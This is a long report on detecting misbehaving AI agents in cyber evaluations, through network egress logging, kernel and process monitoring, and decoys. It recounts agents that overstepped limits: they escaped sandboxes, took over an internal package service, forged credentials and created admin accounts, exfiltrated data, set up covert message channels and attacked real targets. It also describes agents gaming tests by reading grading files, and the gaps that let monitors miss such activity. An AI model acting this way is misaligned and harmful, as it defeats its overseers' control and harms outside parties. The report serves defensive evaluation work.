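### Why detectors do worse outside the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why so few organisations used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite good results in a large research literature. They explained that machine learning is good at matching new cases to known examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then sorts new messages by their resemblance to each. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to recognise attacks by their lack of resemblance to anything it has seen. This works only if the training data cover all normal activity, which they never do on a real network.

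Mistakes also do more harm than in other applications. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but a false security alert takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Network traffic is also so varied that harmless activity keeps producing patterns the detector has not seen. Even when an alert correctly flags unusual activity, the analyst still has to work out whether it was harmful, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. Researchers have trouble measuring progress because realistic data with reliable labels are scarce, and attackers may adapt to the detector.

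Sommer and Paxson advised researchers who use machine learning for security to choose a narrow, well-understood threat and to find out why a detector works before trusting its score. This is sound advice for agent monitoring too, because "misbehaviour" is far too broad a target for one baseline.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined how often researchers make avoidable mistakes when they evaluate such detectors. It defined ten pitfalls, and two reviewers looked for them in each of 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where a detector benefits from information it would not have in practice, affected 73%. More than half of the papers tested only in the laboratory,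 used unsuitable performance measures, or did not properly consider attacks on the detector.

Arp and colleagues also showed how much such mistakes can matter. They trained two detectors of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store. The first detector then caught 85% of malicious apps instead of 96%, and the second caught 73% instead of 88%. Accuracy changed little, falling from 99.4% to 98.0% for the first detector. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, which means the detector had partly learned where apps came from.

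Agent monitoring could easily repeat this mistake. Nine of AISI's ten bad runs came from Mythos 5, so a detector trained on them might learn to recognise Mythos 5's writing style. It would do well on more runs from the same evaluation but could fail completely on another model. Testing it on models, tasks and incidents left out of its training would expose the problem, although the public record contains few incidents to hold back.

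Other pitfalls also have equivalents in agent evaluations. An evaluator who sets an alert threshold after seeing which runs were bad will overestimate how well it works on the next batch. Mixing old and new runs in the training data lets a detector learn from incidents that happened after the runs it is tested on. Arp and colleagues also recommend comparing complex detectors with simple ones. They found that a basic linear classifier beat a neural network at spotting vulnerable code on the network's own dataset. A proposed AI monitor should at least have to beat a short list of hand-written rules.

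Of the 135 authors contacted from the 30 papers, 49 replied, and all of them agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall. Of those who replied, 92% thought laboratory-only testing was frequent in security papers, and 77% thought the same of the base-rate fallacy.

Laboratory results also leave out the attackers that real organisations fail to notice. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations that the Google-owned security company carried out during 2025. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed them, up from 11 the year before. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. In the rest, they learned of the intrusion from an outside party (34%) or from the attackers (14%).

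Attackers who announce themselves mostly want a ransom, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. An agent looking for a flag has no reason to announce itself. Espionage may be a better comparison, since spies don't announce themselves either, and the median lag in espionage cases was 122 days. But spies work hard to stay hidden, and most of the agents in the 2026 incidents did not. AISI's three days and OpenAI's eleven and a half compare reasonably well with the industry median, while Anthropic's lags of several months are closer to the espionage figure. Mandiant's figures, like the lags in the 2026 incidents, leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so they are probably too low.

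Weak detectors only partly explain these delays. Mandiant attributes many long intrusions to equipment that produces no standard security telemetry, such as devices at the edge of a network, where even a perfect detector would have no data to examine. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant Consulting, recommends extending telemetry to such equipment. Because attackers change their tools and infrastructure quickly, Kutscher also recommends relying less on fixed lists of known threats and more on detecting departures from normal behaviour, and advises treating even routine malware alerts as urgent.

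The advice to treat every minor alert as urgent is hard to reconcile with Axelsson's arithmetic. It would overwhelm most teams unless they first combined related alerts, which Mandiant also recommends. But Kutscher has a good reason for urgency. In 2025, the median time between one criminal group gaining access and another group being able to use it was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Waiting for more evidence is riskier when attackers are fast, and agents can be fast too.

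### How agent runs differ from ordinary networks

Some of the difficulties Sommer and Paxson describe apply fully to agent runs. There are too few confirmed serious incidents to train a detector on, and two agents given the same task may solve it in very different ways. False alarms and missed incidents are also both harmful.

Evaluators also have advantages over a company's security team. They know what each agent has been asked to do, and they can run the same task repeatedly, whereas a company can't repeat a workday with the same staff and the same work. A baseline for one task can be much narrower than a baseline for a whole network, where email, backups and software updates mix together.

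The advantage is limited because there are often few comparable runs. Suppose a rule flags any run that uses more tokens than every earlier run of the same task by the same model. After six harmless runs, the next harmless run has a one-in-seven chance of being flagged. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 earlier runs, and more if the rule watches several measures at once. METR had only six runs per task, and AISI's 122 runs averaged only about nine for each combination of model and simulated network. Combining runs from different models gives a larger but less comparable baseline.

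Each run also leaves an unusually complete record. An agent's transcript usually includes some of its reasoning, whereas an office worker's network logs don't show why the worker opened a file. A reviewer can therefore often find out quickly whether an unusual run was harmful, which narrows the semantic gap if the transcript is accurate.

Keeping logs is as important as recording them, because an intrusion can go unnoticed for longer than the logs are kept. Mandiant warns that companies often delete logs after 90 days, while intrusions involving one stealthy piece of malware lasted 393 days on average. Anthropic found its January incident in August, in transcripts that would have been deleted under a 90-day limit. Evaluators can also test a new detector on old transcripts, including those with known incidents, whereas a network team can do this only with whatever logs it happened to keep.

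### What is normal when the task is hacking?

Denning's idea relies on attacks looking different from ordinary use, but in a cybersecurity evaluation attacks are part of ordinary use. AISI notes that agents often explore their test environment to learn what they can reach, and capture-the-flag exercises require them to break into something. A signature for scanning or the use of a stolen password would therefore flag many successful, well-behaved runs.

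This makes the 1% false-positive rate in the earlier examples optimistic. If half of the harmless runs set off the detector, its precision would fall from 89% to about 15%, even at AISI's exceptionally high base rate.

An evaluator can define normal behavior by comparing a run with other runs of the same exercise. This could have helped with the Mythos 5 run that published a malicious package. Anthropic describes the steps the model took to open the account it needed, which included looking for an email address and a phone number and trying several ways to get money to pay for the number. Ordinary attempts at the exercise would probably contain nothing like this, however much hacking they involved. In another incident, the agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one. Scanning is normal in such an exercise, but an evaluator who knows how many machines it contains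 would not expect 9,000 targets.

The comparison fails when many runs go wrong together. Agents that share a faulty environment tend to reach the same dead end and may find the same way around it. In a group as large as the one on OpenAI's message board, each misbehaving agent looks normal. This is the old problem of learning an attack as part of the baseline. Evaluators can reduce it by building the baseline from reviewed runs in a checked environment, instead of using whatever runs they have.

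The other way to define normal is by what is permitted. Scarfone and Mell describe a third detection method, stateful protocol analysis, which compares activity with a specification of how a communication protocol should work. For example, only a few commands are appropriate before a user logs in to a file server, so a command that is suspicious before login can be harmless afterwards. In an agent evaluation, a network scan would raise an alert only if it targeted a network other than the assigned one.

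A scope rule like this needs no training period, and it works the same way whether one agent breaks it or a thousand do. It can also have a very low false-positive rate, which the base-rate calculation shows is the most valuable property when bad runs are rare. For example, if an exercise should have no internet access, a single successful connection to an outside machine is enough for an alert.

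The rule is harder to write when the scope is loose. AISI, for example, had not specifically told its agents to avoid using their internet access against real people. The rule's details also matter. In Anthropic's case of the shared company name, a rule based on the network addresses of the test machines would have flagged the attack on the real company, while a rule that permitted attacks on anything with that name would have allowed it.

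Scope rules also can't catch an agent that cheats without leaving its assigned machines, because every connection it makes may be permitted.

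## What can network traffic show?

A scope rule that forbids outside connections works only if the evaluator records those connections. Evaluators usually record them at the network boundary, where the logs don't depend on what the agent reports. However, encryption hides much of the content, and an agent can still reach outside systems indirectly through a service it is allowed to use.

### What the boundary records

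Every connection goes to a numerical address and a port, whose number usually indicates the type of service. Before connecting, software normally looks up a name such as github.com in the domain name system (DNS) to get the address. A log of these lookups is easier to read than a list of addresses, and it can reveal an attempt to reach a site even when a firewall blocks the connection. The evaluator can also log the protocol, the start and end times, and the number of bytes sent in each direction.

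Rules that allow or block sites by name often depend on DNS lookups. Cilium is an open-source tool that controls traffic in clusters of machines. *Layer 3 Examples*, a page in its documentation, explains that Cilium routes lookups through a proxy and converts the names into addresses. A rule for a name therefore has the same limitations as a rule for an address. Unrelated websites often share an address, so permitting one can let through traffic to another.

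Most web traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts the page address, the data sent and the reply. An evaluator who can't decrypt it can still see the timing, the amount of data and usually the name of the site. For example, the log might show that an agent sent 40 kilobytes to GitHub, but not whether it was asking about a tool or proposing malicious code.

The evaluator can read the content by sending traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. The proxy ends the sandbox's encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. This works only if the software in the sandbox accepts the proxy's certificate, the digital credential that normally proves a site's identity. Sandbox0's *Network Policy*, the documentation for a sandbox product, lists two exceptions: software that doesn't trust the operator's certificates, and software that accepts only one particular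 certificate. The evaluator has to block such programs or let their traffic through unread. Decrypting the connection also doesn't reveal the contents of a file that the agent encrypted before sending, as OpenAI's agents did with some of the data they stole.

Commercial sandboxes differ in how much they check. The container software company Docker describes a sandbox proxy that restricts which domains a program can contact and blocks non-web traffic, but doesn't inspect the content of the traffic it allows. Docker's *Organization network access policies* describes finer rules, which can depend on the page address and on whether a request fetches or submits data. An evaluator could use such a rule to let an agent download code from GitHub but not post there. This would have hindered both the invented identities and the malicious code change in AISI's most serious case.

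### Three levels of access

The simplest setting is a sandbox with no network connection. With AISI's Inspect, the model runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox doesn't need a connection to it. Some agent programs run inside the sandbox, however, and need one route out, to the model's API (the interface for sending requests to the model).

With an approved list, the agent can reach a few named destinations and the firewall refuses everything else. Detection is nearly as simple as with no network, because any successful connection to an unlisted destination means that something has failed. Refused connections are more ambiguous, since ordinary software often checks for updates without the agent asking. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, recommends testing a new list in audit mode, which logs violations without blocking them. This is safe with a harmless program that follows the intended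 solution, but not with the agent under test.

Refused connections can precede an escape. On July 9, according to OpenAI, an agent that had taken control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and the outbound controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service. Three failed attempts also came before the escape on July 8. An evaluator could review a run when a connection is refused and stop it if one succeeds.

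When agents have open internet access, no destination is forbidden in itself, so the evaluator needs a baseline of normal traffic. If each of AISI's 122 runs had contacted 200 sites, and 5% of those sites were new to AISI's records, a rule that flagged new sites would have raised 1,220 alerts. Those alerts would not have distinguished the ten bad runs from the rest. The rule also would not have flagged GitHub, where much of the harmful activity took place, because many harmless runs presumably used GitHub too. The Tor alert worked because it is unusual for any system to use Tor.

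| Setting | What raises an alert | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| No network | any outside connection | activity inside the sandbox |
| Approved list | any unlisted destination | misuse of a listed destination |
| Open internet | a departure from the baseline | harmful use of ordinary sites |

### Shared services need their own monitoring

Many evaluations let agents install software from a package mirror, an internal copy of public software collections. The mirror has to connect to the internet to update its copies. If an agent makes the mirror contact other servers, the sandbox's traffic log will show only a connection to an approved internal address. The evaluator would need to monitor the mirror's outgoing traffic to detect those other connections.

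The mirror can have its own approved list, limited to the collections it copies. The first outside site that OpenAI's agents reached on July 8 was a bug tracker, which such a list would exclude. The list would be less useful if it included a collection that accepts uploads from anyone. On July 13, agents took over Artifactory partly by having it fetch a malicious package they had placed in an outside storage account.

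The web cache that OpenAI provided for some runs needed similar monitoring. On May 26, agents used the cache to write to Hugging Face. Within an hour, they had built a relay there and sent a Google search through the relay. A log of destinations would have shown only visits to Hugging Face, a plausible site for AI work. A rule against submitting data through the cache would have caught the first write, before the relay existed.

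The same kind of rule could have exposed the message board. Installing a package only requires reading from the mirror, so the rule could flag any file written by a sandbox, excluding the copies the mirror saves of what it downloads. The agents' first stray file, on April 20, would have raised an alert 22 days before the first message. The July board worked differently but also required agents to write to Artifactory. It covered 311 of the service's repositories by the time OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI found other cases in training where agents passed messages without uploading files, so this rule would not catch every channel.

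An alert is more useful if it identifies the run. Many of OpenAI's workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so the account name in a log could not show which agent was responsible. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates an alternative for software on Google's cloud. It gives two sandboxes separate identities, and a rule lets only one of them copy code from GitHub. If each run had its own identity, evaluators could trace its traffic and prevent it from reading what other runs had written.

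Even the connection to the model can reveal more than the evaluator intended. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to find out what it could. At first, the agent could reach outside the sandbox only through internal proxies to language models. One request to the proxies returned the names of over a thousand models that AISI had customised, and the agent used them to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. AISI then added another proxy to hide its internal addresses, but the agent bypassed it by connecting to the services directly. A proxy can log only the traffic that goes through it, so a firewall has to block the other routes. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide to its evaluation infrastructure, includes a layer that lets an organisation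 audit requests to model providers.

### Internal scanning

Scanning is relatively easy to recognise in network traffic because a single machine tries many addresses or ports in a short time, and most of the attempts fail. A monitor can count the destinations and failures without decrypting anything, and in a hacking exercise it can leave out the exercise's own machines.

The count is more informative for a shared service than for a sandbox. OpenAI's responders traced the port sweep in June to agents working through Artifactory, a package mirror that has little reason to contact many internal machines. Counting would not have caught the earliest sign, a single request that agents got Artifactory to send to one of its own internal interfaces on June 12, two weeks before the takeover. Catching that request would have required a list of the internal destinations Artifactory was allowed to contact.

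An agent that never attacks the evaluator's systems may never scan them. AISI found that none of the agents in its July incident tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its internal systems, which they had no need to do because they already had internet access.

### Why volume is a weak signal

The simplest volume rule flags any run that transfers more than a fixed amount of data. According to OpenAI's report, agents took a private archive of 16 megabytes and another private file of 731 megabytes during the Hugging Face breach. For comparison with normal traffic, suppose that installing the software for a task requires downloading between 200 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, depending on which packages the agent chooses. These figures are illustrative, but large software libraries can reach such sizes.

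A limit just above 2 gigabytes would miss both files. A limit of 700 megabytes would catch the larger file but also flag many ordinary installations, and a limit low enough to catch the smaller file would flag every installation.

The larger file was particularly hard to catch this way. Agents first downloaded it to an outside machine, where OpenAI had no boundary to monitor. A few hours later, they brought a copy into OpenAI's environment through Artifactory, so it arrived by the same route and in the same direction as a large software package.

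Separate limits for each direction would work better. A run that installs software receives a lot of data but sends mostly short requests. If a typical run sent 2 megabytes in total, a 16-megabyte upload would stand out, provided it crossed the evaluator's boundary. The limits should apply to the run's total, not to single transfers, because the agents uploaded the archive in five parts.

Some of the most important traffic is too small to trigger any volume limit. The first post on the message board read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", and a stolen password may be even shorter. To detect messages like these, the evaluator has to rely on the destination, the type of request or the content.

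### What evaluators have changed

All three organisations have moved towards default-deny egress, which blocks all outgoing traffic that isn't explicitly allowed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company applied this policy to its own computing clusters, as part of security work done mostly before the July disclosures. That could not help with the first three incidents it disclosed, which happened in another company's test environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only outside connection allowed is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox.

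OpenAI first blocked all outgoing traffic from the affected research environment, then removed Artifactory from it. Its new design lets research systems connect only to approved destinations. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each have their own network controls, so a single failure should not give a workload a complete path out. OpenAI is also trying to prevent a compromised workload from changing its own boundary. On July 19, agents had set up public entry points in its cloud account that potentially exposed some internal systems to traffic from the internet.

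A default-deny rule works only when it is turned on, and products have different defaults. E2B's *Internet access*, the documentation for another sandbox service, says that every sandbox has outbound internet access by default. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Azure's *Control egress*, from Microsoft's cloud platform, suggests a simple test in which evaluators try to reach one site that the rules should block and one that they should allow from inside the sandbox, then check the log of decisions. A test like this would probably have prevented the three incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open.

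It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through an unknown flaw. To find such flaws, Anthropic recommends having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. Its own review of recent internal evaluations found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic's engineers also report that many of their most surprising security failures came from containment, where they have put most of their effort. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep monitoring a network that they believe is closed.

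OpenAI's plan includes alerts for attempts to bypass the restrictions, whether or not they succeed. On approved connections, it adds intrusion detection, exfiltration detection (for data that should not leave) and volumetric detection (for unusual amounts of traffic). Anthropic asks evaluators to monitor network activity continuously, using a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise, and to end any run that goes outside it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring by October 1, and could resume most evaluations. These are the organisations' own accounts of their defences, and OpenAI describes some of its measures as still in progress.

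AISI already had guidance on sandboxing before its July incident. That guidance, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, rates isolation separately for tools (what the agent can run), the host (whether it can break into the machine underneath) and the network (what it can contact), and advises evaluators to match each to the risk of the evaluation. In the July incident, AISI ran its agents in virtual machines, a fairly strong form of host isolation, but left the network open, and the agents did all their damage through the network. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cybersecurity website, similarly tells testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse network access, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

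### Do closed networks make evaluations unrealistic?

AISI deliberately left the network open because it wanted to measure what its agents could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker, who can use the internet. Many of its evaluations also depend on outside services, such as tests of how an agent responds to malicious content on the web.

A closed network may also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. OpenClaw inferred that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, and AISI warns that removing more details might not help, because an empty environment is also a clue. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently or deliberately do badly, which would make the results misleading.

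Open internet access doesn't reliably stop agents from believing they are in a simulation. The agents in Anthropic's incidents had the real internet, and Claude Mythos 5 still persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. AISI cannot be certain that its own agents knew they were dealing with real people. Evaluators can also provide much of what a task needs without open access, using a package mirror for software, saved pages for documentation and simulated machines as targets. They can measure how restricting access affects scores by running the same tasks with open access and with access limited to an approved list.

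AISI's practice suggests that the drawbacks of network controls are often acceptable. AISI already used fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Willison, an independent software developer, found the lack of network restrictions the most surprising part of AISI's report. Willison was not surprised that the agents attacked real targets, given that AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards.

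The objection is strongest for tasks that depend on the live web, because saved pages are a poor substitute for it. For evaluations of its unreleased models that need internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. That condition is hard to meet because network monitoring is weakest when the whole internet is permitted.

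## What can processes, files and logins show?

An agent can do a lot without sending anything across the network boundary. It might read the grading files on its own machine, gain administrator rights there, or leave a program running in the background. The operating system can record all of this, including what happens inside programs that the agent's commands start.

### A process tree

A process is a running program. On Linux, every process except the first has a parent that started it, so a record of all of them forms a tree. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program written in C. Four hours into the run, its process tree might look like this:

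```
harness's command runner
└── shell (user: agent)                  from 10:00
    ├── compiler (user: agent)           10:02 to 10:03
    ├── test program (user: agent)       10:04 to 10:05
    └── helper script (user: agent)      11:40 to 11:42
        └── shell (user: root)           11:41 to 11:42
            └── program (user: root)     from 11:42, still running;

has read a private key
```

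The compiler and the test program fit the task, but the helper script's branch does not. In that branch, the user changes from the agent's account to root, the Linux administrator account. The last program has read a private key unrelated to the bug and is still running more than two hours after the script ended. Any one of these could be innocent, since agents often start background jobs, such as a web server for testing, and many sandboxes let them act as root. A rule that requires two or three of these features together would raise fewer false alarms, but a process that survives the end of the run should trigger an alert by itself.

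The process that started a program, called its parent, is often the most useful clue. *Process execution*, a page in the documentation for the Linux monitoring tool Tetragon, gives the example of a web application that starts a shell. Shells are common, but a web application rarely needs one. The same page recommends recording the folder a program runs in, because malware often runs from a temporary one. Tetragon also records each program's arguments, user, privileges, start and exit, according to its *Process lifecycle* page.

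A transcript can leave out most of an agent's system activity. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded the system activity of coding agents and compared it with their transcripts. One agent wrote a few lines of Python to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The transcript recorded this as a single action, but the system record contained 35 connections.

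### Collecting events in the kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. A program has to send it a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Recording these calls therefore covers every program on the machine, including those the agent wrote.

Linux has a built-in audit system for recording process, file and login activity. Newer tools mostly use eBPF, which lets an operator load small monitoring programs into the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and won't access memory improperly. An eBPF program can discard irrelevant events immediately, which helps because ordinary work such as compiling produces huge numbers of them. Falco, an open-source tool, checks system calls against a set of rules and sends alerts to other systems.

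Falco's rules can also run on tool calls, without a sensor in the kernel. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, describes a tool that does this for coding agents. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records both commands but not what the program then does. CNCF recommends kernel monitoring to track the program's behavior.

The sensor should be outside the agent's container, because an agent with administrator rights inside the container could interfere with anything there. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so one sensor can cover all of them and label each event with the container it came from, according to Falco.

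Stronger isolation makes system calls harder to monitor. A sensor on the host can't follow them inside a microVM, which is a small virtual computer with its own kernel. An older version of the Falco documentation tells operators to install a sensor in each microVM. After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring microVMs for every workload in the affected research environment. This strengthens the barrier around the agent, but it also means the most detailed sensor runs inside the microVM with the agent.

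A sensor on the host is vulnerable if an agent takes control of that machine, as two of OpenAI's agents did on July 9. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) state in *Agent-Warden* that their eBPF monitor relies on the kernel remaining trustworthy. Sending each event to another machine immediately would preserve the record up to a takeover, and an alert for any sensor that stops reporting would help afterwards.

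Sensors slow runs too little to justify leaving them out. Cui and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.2% to 3.5%. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in any of 12 comparisons. The median monitored run was faster in eight of them, almost certainly by chance, since the duration of an agent's runs varies far more than monitoring could plausibly change it.

### Learning what programs normally do

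Fixed rules catch only behaviour that someone thought to forbid. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues instead learned a program's normal behaviour from short sequences of system calls. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

In one worked example, a program normally makes eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. For each call, the method records which calls come one, two and three places later. This gives 18 pairs: three for each of the first five calls, two for the sixth, one for the seventh and none for the last. If the fourth call changes from mmap to open, four of the new sequence's 18 pairs do not match the record, a mismatch rate of 22%.

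The researchers tested the method on sendmail, a common email program. Their 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct entries in the database, so sendmail's normal behaviour was very regular. With sequences of six calls, other programs had mismatch rates of about 5% to 32% against sendmail's database. Successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program had lower rates, from 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless fault that forwarded mail in an endless loop had a rate of 1.8%, higher than some attacks had. The messages were artificial, so the results don't show how many false alarms a working mail server would have produced.

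Later researchers have applied sequence models to agents' tool calls. But an agent keeps writing new programs, while Sendmail runs the same code every day, so the original method is better suited to the fixed services around an agent. OpenAI's Artifactory, for example, did a narrow range of jobs. Its system calls probably departed from their usual pattern on June 29, when agents first ran their own code inside it. That was six days before the outage led responders to the takeover.

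### Following cause and effect

Other detectors look at how events are connected. A provenance graph links processes, files and network connections by cause and effect. If one program writes a file and another reads it hours later, the graph connects them even though neither started the other. An analyst can trace a suspicious upload back through several such steps.

Cui and colleagues track an agent's activity by marking its processes, the files they write, and any process that later reads those files. In a controlled test, their tool reconstructed a chain of events that was missing from the application's own trace. Graphs of these links are less useful for long runs, because a process that stays active for hours becomes linked to so much activity that the links explain little.

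Researchers have trained many detectors to find anomalies in provenance graphs, and often report excellent results. In *PIDSMaker*, Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) point out that these results are hard to compare because researchers prepare, split and label their data differently. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested several detectors under the same conditions. A plain list of the program names and paths seen during training matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures across four datasets. A more complex model clearly helped on only one dataset, which had the richest descriptions of each event.

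The detectors did worse on real company machines. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *How Far Should We Need to Go*. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious item higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 61% for a cryptocurrency-mining attack and 57% for long-term data theft. In a separate test, training the detectors on a different machine lowered their average AUC by about 27 percentage points. Evaluators may see a similar drop when they test a new model.

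Xiao and colleagues also ran the detectors for a week on a machine whose normal activity kept changing, which is probably the closest match to an agent's sandbox. Three of the five had false-positive rates above 23%. Grouping similar alerts reduced one detector's rate from about 25% to 10%. Orthrus, the most conservative detector, stayed below 1%. In the mining attack, it flagged an average of nine of roughly 31,700 malicious items, with nine false alarms. That would be too little to reconstruct the attack well, but enough to prompt an investigation. It flagged nothing malicious in the data theft.

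Bühler and colleagues measured how much agents vary when they repeat a task. They scored how similar runs were in the programs, files and network hosts they used, where 1 means identical proportions. Repeated runs of the same task by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra averaged only 0.60, compared with 0.30 for sets that mixed in runs of a very different task. In one set of three runs by another model, one run used a download program 32 times and the other two never used it. All three passed, and the unusual run had simply tried extra web searches.

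### Fixed rules and stated intentions

Since baselines are this loose, Bühler and colleagues used fixed rules for security. The rules raise an alert when an agent's processes read credentials, change files outside the workspace, gain privileges, run programs from untrusted places or contact unlisted hosts. If a task needs one of these actions, the evaluator adds an exception for that task.

In 25 test runs, the researchers planted instructions to run a harmful script in the agent's reference files. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those runs. All four misses involved the same backdoor, a changed setting inside the workspace, where the rules allowed writing. The rules raised no alerts in the other seven runs or in 25 runs without the instructions. That is encouraging but far from proof of a very low false-positive rate, since a detector that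 wrongly flags 9% of harmless runs would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of these 32.

File records can also expose cheating. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of model and task in which all three runs had passed. Agents had read the grading tests in six and run the benchmark's own solution in two, always with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two people found these cases by reading summaries of the system records, but a rule that flagged access to those files would have been enough. Evaluators can prevent this kind of cheating by keeping the tests and solution out of the sandbox until the agent has finished.

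A rule still can't show why an agent opened a file. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect system events with the model output that led to them. It captures the text exchanged with the model and uses eBPF to record processes, files and connections. It links an event to a model response in three ways: the process descends from the agent, the event follows within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or a file name, address or command from the response appears in the system call. A second language model then checks the combined record for actions that don't fit the agent's goal.

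Tests of the tool covered three cases. In the first, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The tool condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model identified the attack. The tool also caught an agent repeating the same failed search, and it showed that six agents working together were delaying each other by locking shared files. These cases show that the method can work, but they provide no detection rate or false-positive rate. The reported 2.9% slowdown is also uncertain, because it comes from three tasks with only three runs in each condition.

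An evaluator can get the model's text from the harness, which makes this kind of linking easier. Timing is less useful for background jobs, which may act hours after the response that started them, so the evaluator has to use the process tree instead. In the more direct approach of *EPISTEME* (2026), the agent has to choose an intention from a fixed list with every tool call, and the system checks it against the effects that the harness observes. If an agent declares that it is only reading and then changes a file, a simple program can detect the mismatch. Detecting effects that the harness can't observe would still require a kernel sensor.

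### New accounts and borrowed credentials

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who uses someone else's account, because the programs themselves would behave normally. Login and permission records help detect such intruders.

New accounts are among the clearest signals. OpenAI's agents created two administrator accounts on Artifactory about nine days before responders discovered the takeover. Staff seldom need to create such accounts and can announce them in advance, so an alert on every new one would probably have caused few false alarms. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

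An agent can sometimes gain access without creating a new account. On July 19, agents in one run found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used it to make a valid administrator credential. If a service keeps a list of the credentials it issues, an evaluator can check the ones in use against that list. A valid credential that the service never issued is strong evidence of forgery.

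Permission requests can be informative even when they fail. In May, agents asked for access to two restricted datasets on Hugging Face. Within an evaluator's systems, a run that asks for permissions its task doesn't need is worth investigating. Unusual calls of this general kind triggered OpenAI's July 19 alert.

A genuine credential can also be used from the wrong place. During the Hugging Face breach, agents used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. A check for machines that had never connected before could have raised an alert. Evaluators can apply a stricter check, because they know which credentials they gave each run and which sandbox should use them.

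General security products are less suited to this. In a week of data from customers' Windows machines, Sophos (2026) found that ordinary AI agents were setting off its existing detection rules, including those for credential access. Sophos, which sells these products, does not call the activity malicious. A developer's agent may legitimately need to read a stored password, so evaluators need rules that take account of the task.

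### Decoys

A decoy, or honeytoken, is a fake credential, file or account that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026), which proposes a way to generate decoys, traces the idea to Spitzner, who described several types, and to Juels and Rivest, who hid false passwords among real ones. An attempt to log in with one of these false passwords shows that the password database has leaked.

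A decoy credential avoids the problem of learning normal behaviour. Agents may solve a task in many ways, but none should involve the decoy, so false alarms can be very rare. The alert should depend on someone using the credential rather than opening its file, because an ordinary search through a folder may open every file in it.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against small language models that were trying to export protected records from a simulated service. In two early sessions, the agent ignored the decoys and used a real key that the service had leaked. Ghifiardi then put a decoy in the place of the leaked key and ran 20 sessions in each of three conditions with another model:

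| Condition | Sessions with stolen records | Sessions in which the decoy raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | no decoy |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | no decoy |
| Decoy in place of the leaked key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Prevention came entirely from removing the leak. The decoy added detection and identified the client responsible. The decoy worked because it was where the agent was already looking. Placing it there was easy because the experiment told the agent where to look.

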